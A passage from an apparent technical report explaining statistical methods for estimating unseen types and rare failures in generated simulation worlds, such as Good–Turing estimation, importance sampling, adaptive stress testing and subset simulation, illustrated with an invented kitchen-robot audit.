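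Knowing how an event happens can reduce the required sample much further. Suppose a kitchen leaks only if a burner valve is open and its flame is out, and that the two faults occur independently. The company checks 1,500 kitchens and finds neither fault. The highest leak rate that would still leave a 5% chance of this result is one in a million, with each fault in one kitchen in 1,000. If the company checked only for leaks, it would need three million kitchens with no leaks to reach the same bound.

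The bound depends almost entirely on the assumption that the faults are independent. If they always occur together, perhaps because both appear only in abandoned kitchens, the 1,500 clean kitchens only limit leaks to one in 500. That limit is 2,000 times weaker than the one that assumes independence, and the clean sample can't show which is right.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) found the same sensitivity in a published test of whether AI agents could carry out a dangerous task. The testers divided the task into four milestones and gave each agent ten attempts at each milestone, starting from a prepared state. Two Gemini models each failed all 40 attempts. The paper then calculated how many attempts an agent could make in deployment with its chance of completing the task staying at or below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent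 back to the beginning, a simple bound gives 169 attempts and a computer-assisted proof gives 185. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results support only 10 attempts.

Both answers also assume that an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to pass the next one than an agent the testers placed there. The test doesn't check this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who reported that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

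## Estimating the world types a sample missed

The bound for unnamed types implies that any type missing from the kitchen company's sample of 10,000 kitchens probably makes up less than 0.1% of the generator's output. But thousands of such types could together make up a large share of the kitchens in which the robot trains. The company can estimate this combined share, called the missing mass, from the number of types that appear only once in its sample.

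Suppose the staff sort the 10,000 kitchens into 2,500 types, of which 1,200 appear once, 400 appear twice, and 900 appear at least three times. A type that makes up one in 10,000 of the generator's kitchens will be missing from about 37% of samples this size and will appear exactly once in another 37%. So for every type this rare that appeared once, there is probably about one more that didn't appear.

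### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass is also the chance that the next kitchen will be of a new type. To estimate it, set aside one kitchen and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999. The kitchen is new to the rest of the sample only if its type appears once in the full sample. That is true of 1,200 of the 10,000 kitchens, so the next kitchen has about a 12% chance of being of a new type. In general, if $f_1$ types appear exactly once in a sample of $n$, the estimate is

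$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It is slightly too high on average, because setting a kitchen aside leaves a sample of $n-1$. If type $i$ has probability $p_i$, the averages are

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_0] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, cite a limit on this bias that comes to about 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 kitchens. Sampling error is larger, and a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 11.2% to 12.8% for the missing mass. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's more cautious bound, which holds for any distribution. At 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the missing mass is at least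 7.3%.

The estimate is very unstable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times, with six different meanings among the answers. Three of those meanings appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. That is close to the true value the researchers assumed, 21%, but the same large-sample formula gives a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. Their remedy pulls unstable estimates toward 50%, but here it moves the estimate only to 20.4%. An auditor who draws 15 kitchens from one prompt will have the same problem.

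The estimate also requires independent draws. If the company draws ten identical kitchens from each prompt, no type will appear exactly once and the estimate will be zero, even if every new prompt would bring a new type. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) makes a similar point about butterflies, which tend to turn up in groups, and treats a day's catch as the independent unit. The company can likewise set aside one whole prompt at a time and calculate the share of kitchens whose type appears under no other prompt.

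Removing duplicates beforehand causes the opposite error. If a filter leaves one kitchen of each type, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%. Outsiders can't use this method on Agent World Model's 1,000 public environments because its developers had already removed the near-duplicates.

### A lower bound on the number of missing types

Anne Chao's estimator uses the types seen twice as well. Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of times type $i$ appears in a sample on average. For rare types, the Poisson distribution gives the chances of zero, one and two appearances as $e^{-\lambda_i}$, $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and $\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}/2$. Adding these over all types gives the expected numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice:

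$$\mathbb{E}[f_0] = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f_1] = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad 2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2] = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum can't exceed the product of the other two. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones gives

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

For the kitchens this is 1,200² / 800, so the company estimates that at least 1,800 types are missing, for a total of at least 4,300. This lower bound is exact if all types are equally common, but the true number can be far higher when some are much rarer than others.

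The 12% estimate doesn't depend on how many types share that probability. If 1,800 types share it, their average probability is one in 15,000. A million types could share it instead, and about 1,200 of them would still appear once in the sample. Lladser, Gouet and Reeder (2011), in *Extrapolation of Urn Models via Poissonization*, recommend that microbiologists estimate the unsampled share of an environment because even a small share could contain a vast number of species.

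Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, tested many such estimators on real and simulated data. Simple estimators based on types seen once gave accurate lower bounds in several of the simulations. They tended to underestimate the total when some types were much more common than others and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of the population. The review also warns that errors in reading DNA create false singletons, which are sequences that appear only once. Biologists often delete all singletons to remove the false ones.

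Labeling errors can likewise inflate the number of kitchen types seen once. If the software misreads 2% of the kitchens, and each error produces a unique combination of labels, that number rises from 1,200 to about 1,400. The estimated missing mass rises to about 14%, and the lower bound to about 2,450 types. Deleting every singleton would be worse, because it would reduce the estimated missing mass to zero. The staff could instead inspect a random 200 of the singletons and reduce the singleton count by the share that turn out to be errors.

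### Predicting what a larger sample would add

The company may want to know how many new types it would find by generating more kitchens. A species accumulation curve shows the number of types found against the number of kitchens generated. In the example, the curve has reached 2,500 types, and the Good–Turing estimate is its current slope, about 12 new types per 100 kitchens. The slope falls as the company generates more kitchens.

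Good and Toulmin worked out how to extend the curve. If the company draws $t$ times as many additional kitchens as it already has, the expected number of new types is

$$\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-t\lambda_i}\right) = t\,\mathbb{E}[f_1] - t^2\,\mathbb{E}[f_2] + t^3\,\mathbb{E}[f_3] - \dots$$

The left side adds up each type's chance of being absent from the old sample and present in the new one. Expanding the second exponential as a power series gives the right side, which the company can estimate from its counts. For 1,000 more kitchens, $t$ is 0.1 and the first two terms give 120 − 4, or 116 new types. The later terms add less than three.

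In the best-known example, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, and found 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Alternately adding and subtracting the counts (118 − 74 + 44 − ...) gives an estimate of 75 new species, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015).

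The formula fails when the second trip is much longer than the first. If it were three times as long, the last entry in Corbet's table, six species caught 15 times each, would alone add $6 \times 3^{15}$, or about 86 million species. Efron and Thisted reduced the problem in 1976 by giving the later terms less weight. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that this method amounts to cutting the series off at random points and averaging the results. The error alternates between too high and too low from one cutoff to the next, so averaging cancels much of it.

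Orlitsky and colleagues also proved how far ahead any estimator can predict without assumptions about the distribution. They measure error as the average squared mistake, divided by the square of the number of additional draws. For their smoothed estimators, the worst-case error is at most about $n^{-1/t}$, leaving out a constant factor. With 10,000 kitchens, this is 0.01 at $t = 2$, 0.16 at $t = 5$ and 0.37 at $t = 9.2$, the natural logarithm of 10,000. By comparison, guessing that half of the additional kitchens will be new types has a worst-case error of 0.25. No estimator can do much better than the smoothed ones, so predictions become unreliable once $t$ approaches $\log n$. To double that range, the company would have to square its sample size, to 100 million kitchens.

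Predictions beyond that range need an assumption about the rare types. Eriksson, like earlier researchers, assumes that their probabilities follow a power law, and estimates its exponent as the share of observed types that appear once. For the kitchens this is 1,200/2,500, or 0.48. A million more kitchens would then bring

$$2{,}500 \times \left(101^{0.48} - 1\right) \approx 20{,}400$$

new types. The same power law implies that about 310 types should have appeared twice in the sample, compared with the actual 400, so the company has some reason to doubt this prediction.

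No sample can determine the total number of types unless there is a limit on how rare a type can be. The generator might have a trillion types that together make up a billionth of its output, and 10,000 kitchens would almost certainly include none of them. Even if no type is rarer than one in a million, results that Orlitsky and colleagues cite imply that estimating the total to within 100,000 types requires about 400,000 kitchens, again leaving out a constant factor.

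A developer might be able to calculate a floor for a generator that picks kitchen parts at random from fixed lists, but could usually count that generator's possible types directly. A neural generator has no obvious floor.

### Looking for duplicates

An older method estimates the number of types by checking a sample for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a leading kind of image generator. The method relies on the birthday paradox, which is that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday even though there are 365 possible days. A sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ draws from $N$ equally common types is quite likely to contain a repeat. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of images, used software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs and checked those pairs by eye. If batches of size $s$ usually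 contained a duplicate, they estimated that the generator had about $s^2$ different images.

Two GANs trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photos produced duplicate faces in at least half of their batches of about 400, which suggests that each could produce fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. A third GAN reached that rate with batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million. The duplicates were not copies of training photos. A GAN trained on small pictures of everyday objects reached the same rate with batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and with batches of 500 for airplanes and ships.

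The test can't distinguish a small repertoire from a large one in which a single image is very common. Arora and Zhang point out that a generator that returns one image 10% of the time will probably repeat it within 20 draws, however varied its other images are. The test estimates 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the RKE score when two images count as either identical or completely different. It is therefore a quick check for heavy repetition but a poor guide to rare types.

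### Bugs, theorems and blind spots

Fuzzing finds bugs by running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop. Marcel Böhme treats each kind of program behavior as a species. If a million inputs have triggered 20 behaviors exactly once, the next input has about a 20 in a million chance of triggering a new one. Lee and Böhme later used a genetic algorithm to search for better formulas and found some with about 80% of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error, which makes the typical error about a tenth smaller.

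Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that Böhme's estimate applies to the fuzzer's inputs, not to what users will do. They apply the same formula to users' bug reports. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true missing mass of 27.7%. The estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average, and it fell below the true value in 47% of the simulated samples. The kitchen company's 12% applies only to the mix of prompts in the audit and could also be too low, so a cautious decision would use the top of the interval.

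Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used smoothed extrapolation to estimate how many theorems language models can name. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the names against reference sites and merged names that led to the same page. GPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. Including the estimated unseen theorems reversed the order, with totals of 1,189 for GPT-4o and 1,064 for GPT-3.5.

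That reversal depends on a very long extrapolation. The team tested its method by hiding some of the answers and predicting what the hidden part contained, and the predictions were accurate up to $t = 3$. But the published totals use $t = 100$, and the logarithm of 600,000 answers is only about 13. At $t = 100$, the result can depend heavily on $k$, the number of terms in the formula. If every item had appeared exactly once, the formula would predict 5.8 times as many unseen items as seen ones with $k = 6$, and 9.5 times as many with $k = 10$. The theorem totals varied little with $k$, which is reassuring about the calculation but can't confirm a prediction so far beyond the tested range.

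A system may need several examples of a situation before it can handle it, so Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure the total probability of all states that appear fewer than $\tau$ times in the data. They call this the blind-spot mass, and with $\tau = 1$ it is the missing mass. For $\tau = 5$, they estimate it at about 95% in 1,674 short recordings from wearable motion sensors and 275 hospital admissions.

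Although the paper presents this as a Good–Turing method, the reported figures treat each state's share of the sample as its true probability. States that never appear therefore count for nothing. The Good–Turing estimate for types seen fewer than $\tau$ times is

$$\hat{B}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{\tau} j\, f_j$$

and the simpler calculation leaves out the last term. For the kitchens with $\tau = 2$, the Good–Turing version gives (1,200 + 800)/10,000, or 20%, while the simpler one gives 12%. The correction could only raise the paper's 95%.

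The match between sensors and hospitals is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how finely the researchers divided the sensor data. The sensor recordings covered 12 activities, with an average of about 140 recordings each. They reached 95% only after the researchers subdivided the activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. In a public dataset of the same kind, the blind-spot mass also rose as they refined 14 states into 44 and then 78.

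### What counts as one type

Every estimate in this section depends on the rule for deciding when two worlds are the same. The table shows invented counts for four such rules applied to the same 10,000 kitchens.

| Two kitchens are the same type if they share | Types seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated missing mass | Estimated minimum of unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove fuel and aisle width | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
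| The labels used so far | 2,500 | 1,200 | 400 | 12% | 1,800 |
| Those labels and the position of every appliance | 7,300 | 6,000 | 800 | 60% | 22,500 |
| Every pixel of the first frame | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% | about 50 million |

When each rule subdivides the previous rule's types, the estimated missing mass cannot fall, because a type seen once is still seen only once under a stricter rule. The last row uses a corrected version of Chao's formula, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, that works even when no type appears twice. Its estimate of 50 million reflects only the sample size, and drawing twice as many kitchens without a repeat would roughly quadruple it.

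*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in real model output. The researchers had a language model suggest short instructions that might improve a prompt, such as "no filler words", and collected three runs of 60 instructions for each of five benchmarks. They then grouped the instructions by the share of words they had in common. When two instructions had to share at least half of their words to count as the same, nearly every one was its own type, and the estimated chance of a new type stayed near 100%. When a quarter was enough, that chance fell as the sample grew, and Chao's formula gave totals from about 191 to 550 types, depending on the benchmark. They conclude that whether the space of instructions appears to run out depends on the grouping rule and not on the task.

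Even with the looser rule, the estimated totals were unstable. For one benchmark the estimate was 337, but leaving out one run at a time gave values from 159 to 498. With a stronger model suggesting the instructions, the estimate was 1,061.

The choice of clustering method has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues grouped language models' answers on 12 topics in several ways. One method found 4 to 23 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and a third 20 to 52. Some methods also leave unusual items out of every cluster. Xin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe giving each leftover item its own cluster in *UCS*, a method for choosing the examples in a prompt. If 500 of the company's kitchens were left over, this would add 500 types seen once and raise the estimated missing mass by 5 percentage points.

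An auditor should therefore choose several rules, from coarse to fine, before looking at the sample, and report results for each. Publishing the number of types seen once, twice and so on under each rule would let readers recalculate the estimates. A single figure such as "12% missing" means little without the rule, and a developer could lower it by merging types.

The auditor can also test the estimates for each rule. The company could estimate the missing mass from 5,000 of its kitchens and then count how many of the other 5,000 belong to new types. *Forking* (2026), a study of how language models overfit repeated text, did this on a much larger scale. It counted which word fragments followed each context in about 50 million fragments of text and checked its estimates at 49 million positions in a separate set. The estimates tracked the drop in novelty for more common contexts but were too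 low overall.

This test can't show which rule matters for training, so at least one should group kitchens by the behavior they require of the robot, such as its route and grip.

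## Directed search for rare worlds

The company could steer the generator toward kitchens with gas leaks by changing the prompts or random numbers it supplies, rather than generating millions more kitchens in the hope of seeing a leak.

The company might do this to watch the robot deal with a leak, or to learn how often leaks occur without steering. A search that finds a leak on its 200th attempt is enough for watching the robot, but one in 200 isn't the usual leak rate. To estimate that rate, the company has to know how much the steering changed the probability of each kitchen it drew.

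### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws worlds from a deliberately skewed distribution and then corrects for the skew. Write $P(w)$ for the usual probability of world $w$ and $q(w)$ for its probability under the skewed distribution, called the proposal. Each world gets the weight $P(w)/q(w)$, and the estimated rate of an event is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{event in } w_i]\,\frac{P(w_i)}{q(w_i)}$$

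The term in brackets is 1 if the event occurs in world $w_i$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the proposal makes a world 50 times as likely as usual, that world gets a weight of 1/50. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every world in which the event could occur.

Suppose the company generates its kitchens with code that leaves a burner valve open in one kitchen in 100,000. Whether gas then builds up depends on the flame, the windows and the rest of the room, and the company doesn't know how often this happens. It changes the code to leave the valve open in every test kitchen, so each test kitchen gets a weight of 0.00001/1. If gas builds up in 100 of 1,000 test kitchens, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million.

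When all the weights are equal and a share $r$ of the draws contain the event, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true rate) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}}$$

With $r$ = 0.1 and $n$ = 1,000, this is about 9.5%. With plain sampling, $r$ is one in a million, so reaching 9.5% would take about 110 million kitchens.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the proposal. If a cracked pipe can also fill a kitchen with gas while the valve is shut, the company's test kitchens will never include that case, and the estimate will be too low however many kitchens are sampled. An ideal proposal would draw only worlds with the event, each in proportion to its usual probability. Every weight would then equal the true rate, so a single draw would be enough. But building that proposal requires already knowing the rate, so practical methods only approximate it.

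### What an auditor can vary

An auditor can steer several parts of a world generator, but can't always calculate the weights.

| What the auditor changes | What the weights require |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The usual frequency of each prompt |
| Random noise | Access to the noise, and a proposal with a known formula |
| Events added during a run | A stated rate for each event in ordinary use |
| Behavior of people, vehicles or other agents | A model that gives the probability of each action |

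The weight is easiest to compute when the search changes only the prompts. The generator's probabilities, $G(w \mid x)$, are the same in both distributions and cancel, so the weight is the prompt's usual frequency divided by its new one. If the company raises farmhouse prompts from 30% to 90%, each farmhouse kitchen gets a weight of 1/3 and each apartment kitchen a weight of 7. A prompt the company never uses in training has a weight of zero. It can show what the generator is able to produce, but it adds nothing to the estimated rate.

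Correcting for a directed search is harder when the search changes the model's starting noise. Many video generators are diffusion models, which turn random numbers into video step by step. The numbers are independent draws from a bell curve, so their probabilities are known, but there are many of them. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches one driving model that starts from 921,600. Suppose an auditor shifts the average of each number up or down by 0.01, which is 1% of its standard deviation. The logarithms of the weights that correct for this shift then have a standard deviation of 9.6, so a weight one standard deviation above the median is about 15,000 times as large as the median. A handful of samples could easily dominate the estimate.

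A directed search can handle the behavior of other agents if explicit code controls them. In a world generated frame by frame, an agent such as a child is part of the image, and the generator doesn't output a probability for the child's next step.

### The most likely path to a failure

A search for failures will often succeed if it can use any disturbance at all. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no driver could avoid. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore look for the most likely path to a failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as a pilot's turn, and $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, the method maximizes

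$$\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$$

over all paths that end in a failure.

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and at the end it receives a bonus for a failure or a penalty equal to the simulation's distance from one. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the agent learns to favor likely failures. If a child could collide with the robot after one lunge of probability 0.01 or after three unusual movements of probability 0.1 each, the step rewards would total −4.6 and −6.9, and the agent would choose the lunge.

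The method also works on simulators whose internal state is hidden. The agent picks a random seed for each step, and the same sequence of seeds always replays the same path. But the simulator must return the probability of each step, and a generator that returns only video doesn't. A search of that generator's worlds could find failures but not rank them by probability.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison that gave both methods equal computing time on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none.

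The 18% is the search's success rate. In a separate evaluation of a later version, about 0.017% of nearly six million simulated encounters ended in a near collision.

Some of the discoveries were useful. In several three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three were told to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when pilots flew against their instructions or dived suddenly at another aircraft. Because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, Lee and colleagues expect such dives to be even rarer than their model implies. When a search found nothing, they couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

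They also searched for encounters in which one system failed and another didn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 encounters that led to a near collision with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The kitchen company could use a similar search to find kitchens that an updated robot handles worse than the old one.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's route. The method found more failures than the baselines did, and those failures were more likely to occur. A later review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), lists extensions to automated driving and language models. It cautions that neither stress testing nor failure estimation can guarantee a system's performance, because they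 may not cover every scenario.

### Traffic trained to test a car

Stress testing finds failures, but a developer also needs a crash rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to provoke crashes while keeping track of the weights. At each step $k$, another vehicle makes a maneuver $u_k$ in situation $s_k$. The weight of the whole drive is

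$$\prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

where $P$ comes from recorded human driving and $q$ from the trained traffic. At most moments the traffic behaves naturally and the ratio is 1, which helps keep the product from varying wildly over a long drive. A neural network decides when a selected vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

Training that network was difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed these moments, which made up more than 99% of the time steps, from the training data and joined the remaining steps together.

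On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in about one of every 6.3 million 400-meter drives in natural traffic and about one of every 310 in the trained traffic. After weighting, the crash rates estimated from the two environments matched to within the precision of the tests. Reaching a 30% margin of error took 190 million drives in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic.

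The trained traffic could have been even more efficient. A 30% margin at 90% confidence requires about 30 crashes if they all have equal weight, and the trained traffic produces 30 crashes in fewer than 10,000 drives. The other 80,000 or so drives were probably needed because the weights were unequal.

A test that causes more crashes isn't necessarily better. When the network learned from data collected under its own changing policy, the traffic caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low. Keeping the data-collection policy fixed solved the problem.

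Feng and colleagues also put a real automated car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same 30% margin, compared with more than 20 million on each in natural traffic. These results cover other vehicles and road layouts, but adding weather would require data on how often each condition occurs. In follow-up work, *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) compares an adaptive version with the group's earlier testing environment on three vehicle models.

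### Reaching a rare event in stages

Feng and colleagues needed a large amount of driving data and a specially trained network. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal with less preparation by starting with a common event and gradually moving to rarer ones.

Suppose a number $x$, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, determines where a pan's handle points. The robot knocks the pan over if $x$ is 5 or more, which happens in about one kitchen in 3.5 million. The company proceeds as follows:

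1. Draw kitchens from the current proposal, which at first is the ordinary distribution.
2. Keep the 10% with the highest values of $x$.
3. Move the proposal's mean to the average of those kitchens, using weights to correct for earlier moves.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the draws reach 5, then fit the proposal to those draws.
5. Draw a fresh sample and estimate the rate with its weights.

With large samples, the mean moves from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and finally 5.2. More than half of the draws from the last proposal lead to a spill. The method is named after cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the proposal matches the ideal one. Each refit is meant to reduce this mismatch. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the method to sequences of decisions, such as those in a rollout.

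Subset simulation also works in stages but doesn't need weights. It breaks the rare event into a chain of nested events, $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_L$, each contained in the one before, and multiplies their conditional probabilities:

$$P(F_L) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1) \cdots P(F_L \mid F_{L-1})$$

Suppose a child comes within two meters of the robot in 10% of rollouts, within one meter in 10% of those, and so on through six stages, the last of which is a collision. The collision rate is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million, but each stage only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

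At each stage the company keeps the rollouts that came closest and makes many slightly altered copies of them. It rejects any alteration that moves the child back outside the current distance. The alterations must also preserve the usual distribution of worlds. For a diffusion model with starting noise $z$, the company can mix in fresh noise $\xi$:

$$z' = a z + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\xi$$

If $z$ and $\xi$ are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, then $z'$ also follows that distribution, and a value of $a$ near 1 changes the world only slightly. An auditor with access to the noise could therefore estimate a rate without calculating any weights. Access to the seed alone isn't enough, because neighboring seeds give unrelated worlds.

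*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring the probability of a one-in-100,000 event takes roughly 100,000 samples with subset simulation, compared with 10 million for plain sampling with a 10% relative error. Seo and colleagues report that current video models take several minutes per video. At three minutes each, even 100,000 videos would occupy one machine for about 208 days.

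### Forecasts from the tail of a score

Sometimes a developer can forecast an event that has not yet appeared. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability $p$ that each query to a language model produces a given kind of output. They convert this to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. For many distributions the far end of this plot is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend it. The highest score to expect among $n$ queries is

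$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

The kitchen company could try this with leaks. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from measurements and the last two from the line.

| Number of prompts | Leak probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but large misses raised the average error to 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

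The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and it is based on only ten scores. It is also easier to make for a language model, because the probability of a specific output can be computed directly. With a video generator, the company would have to sample tens of thousands of kitchens from one prompt to measure a leak probability of one in 10,000.

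Subset simulation also needs a score to rank worlds by how close they are to the event. SCARCE learns this score from examples by placing samples in an embedding and measuring how close each lies to known failures. In a test on handwritten digits, a classifier misread about 0.40% of slightly altered images. Traditional subset simulation estimated this rate at 0.96%, while SCARCE's best versions estimated it at 0.40%.

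A high score may still not mean that the event occurred. SCARCE can correct for this with a labeled sample. If $A$ is the set of high-scoring worlds and $T$ is the true event, then

$$P(T) = P(A)\,\frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(A \mid T)}$$

Suppose 0.02% of kitchens score high on a leak detector, 30% of those have a leak, and 60% of all kitchens with leaks score high. The leak rate is then 0.0002 × 0.3/0.6, or 0.01%.

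Wang and colleagues used this correction to estimate how often a language model breaks its safety policy, with an average error of 2.6%. But the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, and they were low partly because the researchers multiplied a failure rate of 5% to 25% among hostile users by an assumed share of such users. The correction did not carry over to a different kind of attack, where the error was about 42% with the old correction and 2.9% after the researchers fitted a new one. The kitchen company would likewise have to relabel a sample after changing its prompts.

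The paper also proves that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the event that the score defines. This limits overestimates, but a safety engineer would usually want a limit on underestimates.

### Searches inside learned world models

Seo and colleagues search the noise of neural world models for failures that ordinary sampling misses. A person describes an event in words, such as coffee beans spilling, and a vision-language model judges whether the generated video shows it. The search adjusts the noise over 10 or 20 steps to make the answer "yes" more likely. The robot's actions stay fixed, so the method tests whether those actions could go wrong.

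In a test on recordings of 100 failed robot attempts, the search raised the share of failures that the world model reproduced from 54% to 94%. Because every attempt in that test had failed, the figure doesn't measure how often the search would produce false failures for safe actions. A test with a simple simulated car did measure this, and the search raised few false alarms as long as it kept the noise realistic. Giving less weight to risky examples in the robot's training then raised its success rate from 39% to 71%.

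To keep the noise realistic, the method checks its length and looks for patterns that random noise wouldn't have. These checks can't determine how likely the event is. In the driving model, random noise has a length of about 960. Shifting every number in the noise up or down by 0.01 in a fixed pattern changes that length by only about 0.05, which is well within its normal variation. But random noise would lie that far along the same pattern only about four times in $10^{22}$ draws. An optimizer can therefore find a video that looks ordinary but would never appear in use.

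The search also depends on what the model has learned. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not produce one even when steered. Seo and colleagues add that the search may raise its score without meaningfully changing the video, so a person should check what it finds.

*DreamTest* (2026) searches over starting configurations instead of noise. It trains a world model to generate an episode from a proposed configuration and predict whether an agent would fail, without running the real environment. The developer can then check the most promising configurations in the real environment, since some predicted failures will be the world model's own mistakes. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a similar problem in planning, where a planner that uses an imperfect model drifts toward the situations where the model is most wrong, because the model predicts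 the highest rewards there. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches directly for natural inputs on which world models fail.

### A narrow error bar around the wrong rate

A search can also find one kind of failure and miss another. Suppose the robot knocks over the pan if $x$ is at least 5 or at most −5, because the handle can stick out on either side. The true rate is then about one in 1.7 million. The cross-entropy method, which keeps the highest values of $x$, will still settle on a mean of 5.2. A final sample of 10,000 kitchens will give an estimate of about one in 3.5 million, with a relative error of about 2.4%. The proposal produces values below −5 with a probability of only about one in $10^{24}$ per draw, so the sample will almost certainly contain no sign that the estimate is half the true rate.

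In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested search methods on an event that had two separate regions. A simple cross-entropy search found only one region and underestimated the event's rate by about 50%, although its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A method closely related to subset simulation gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well when the researchers gave it a proposal distribution with two peaks.

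The kitchen company can run many searches from different starting points, reward each for finding something unlike the earlier failures, and then build a proposal with one peak for each kind of failure. It should also draw some kitchens, say 10%, from the ordinary distribution so that no weight exceeds 10. Of 10,000 draws, about 1,000 would be ordinary kitchens, enough to reveal a missed type of failure only if it occurs in at least about 0.3% of kitchens.

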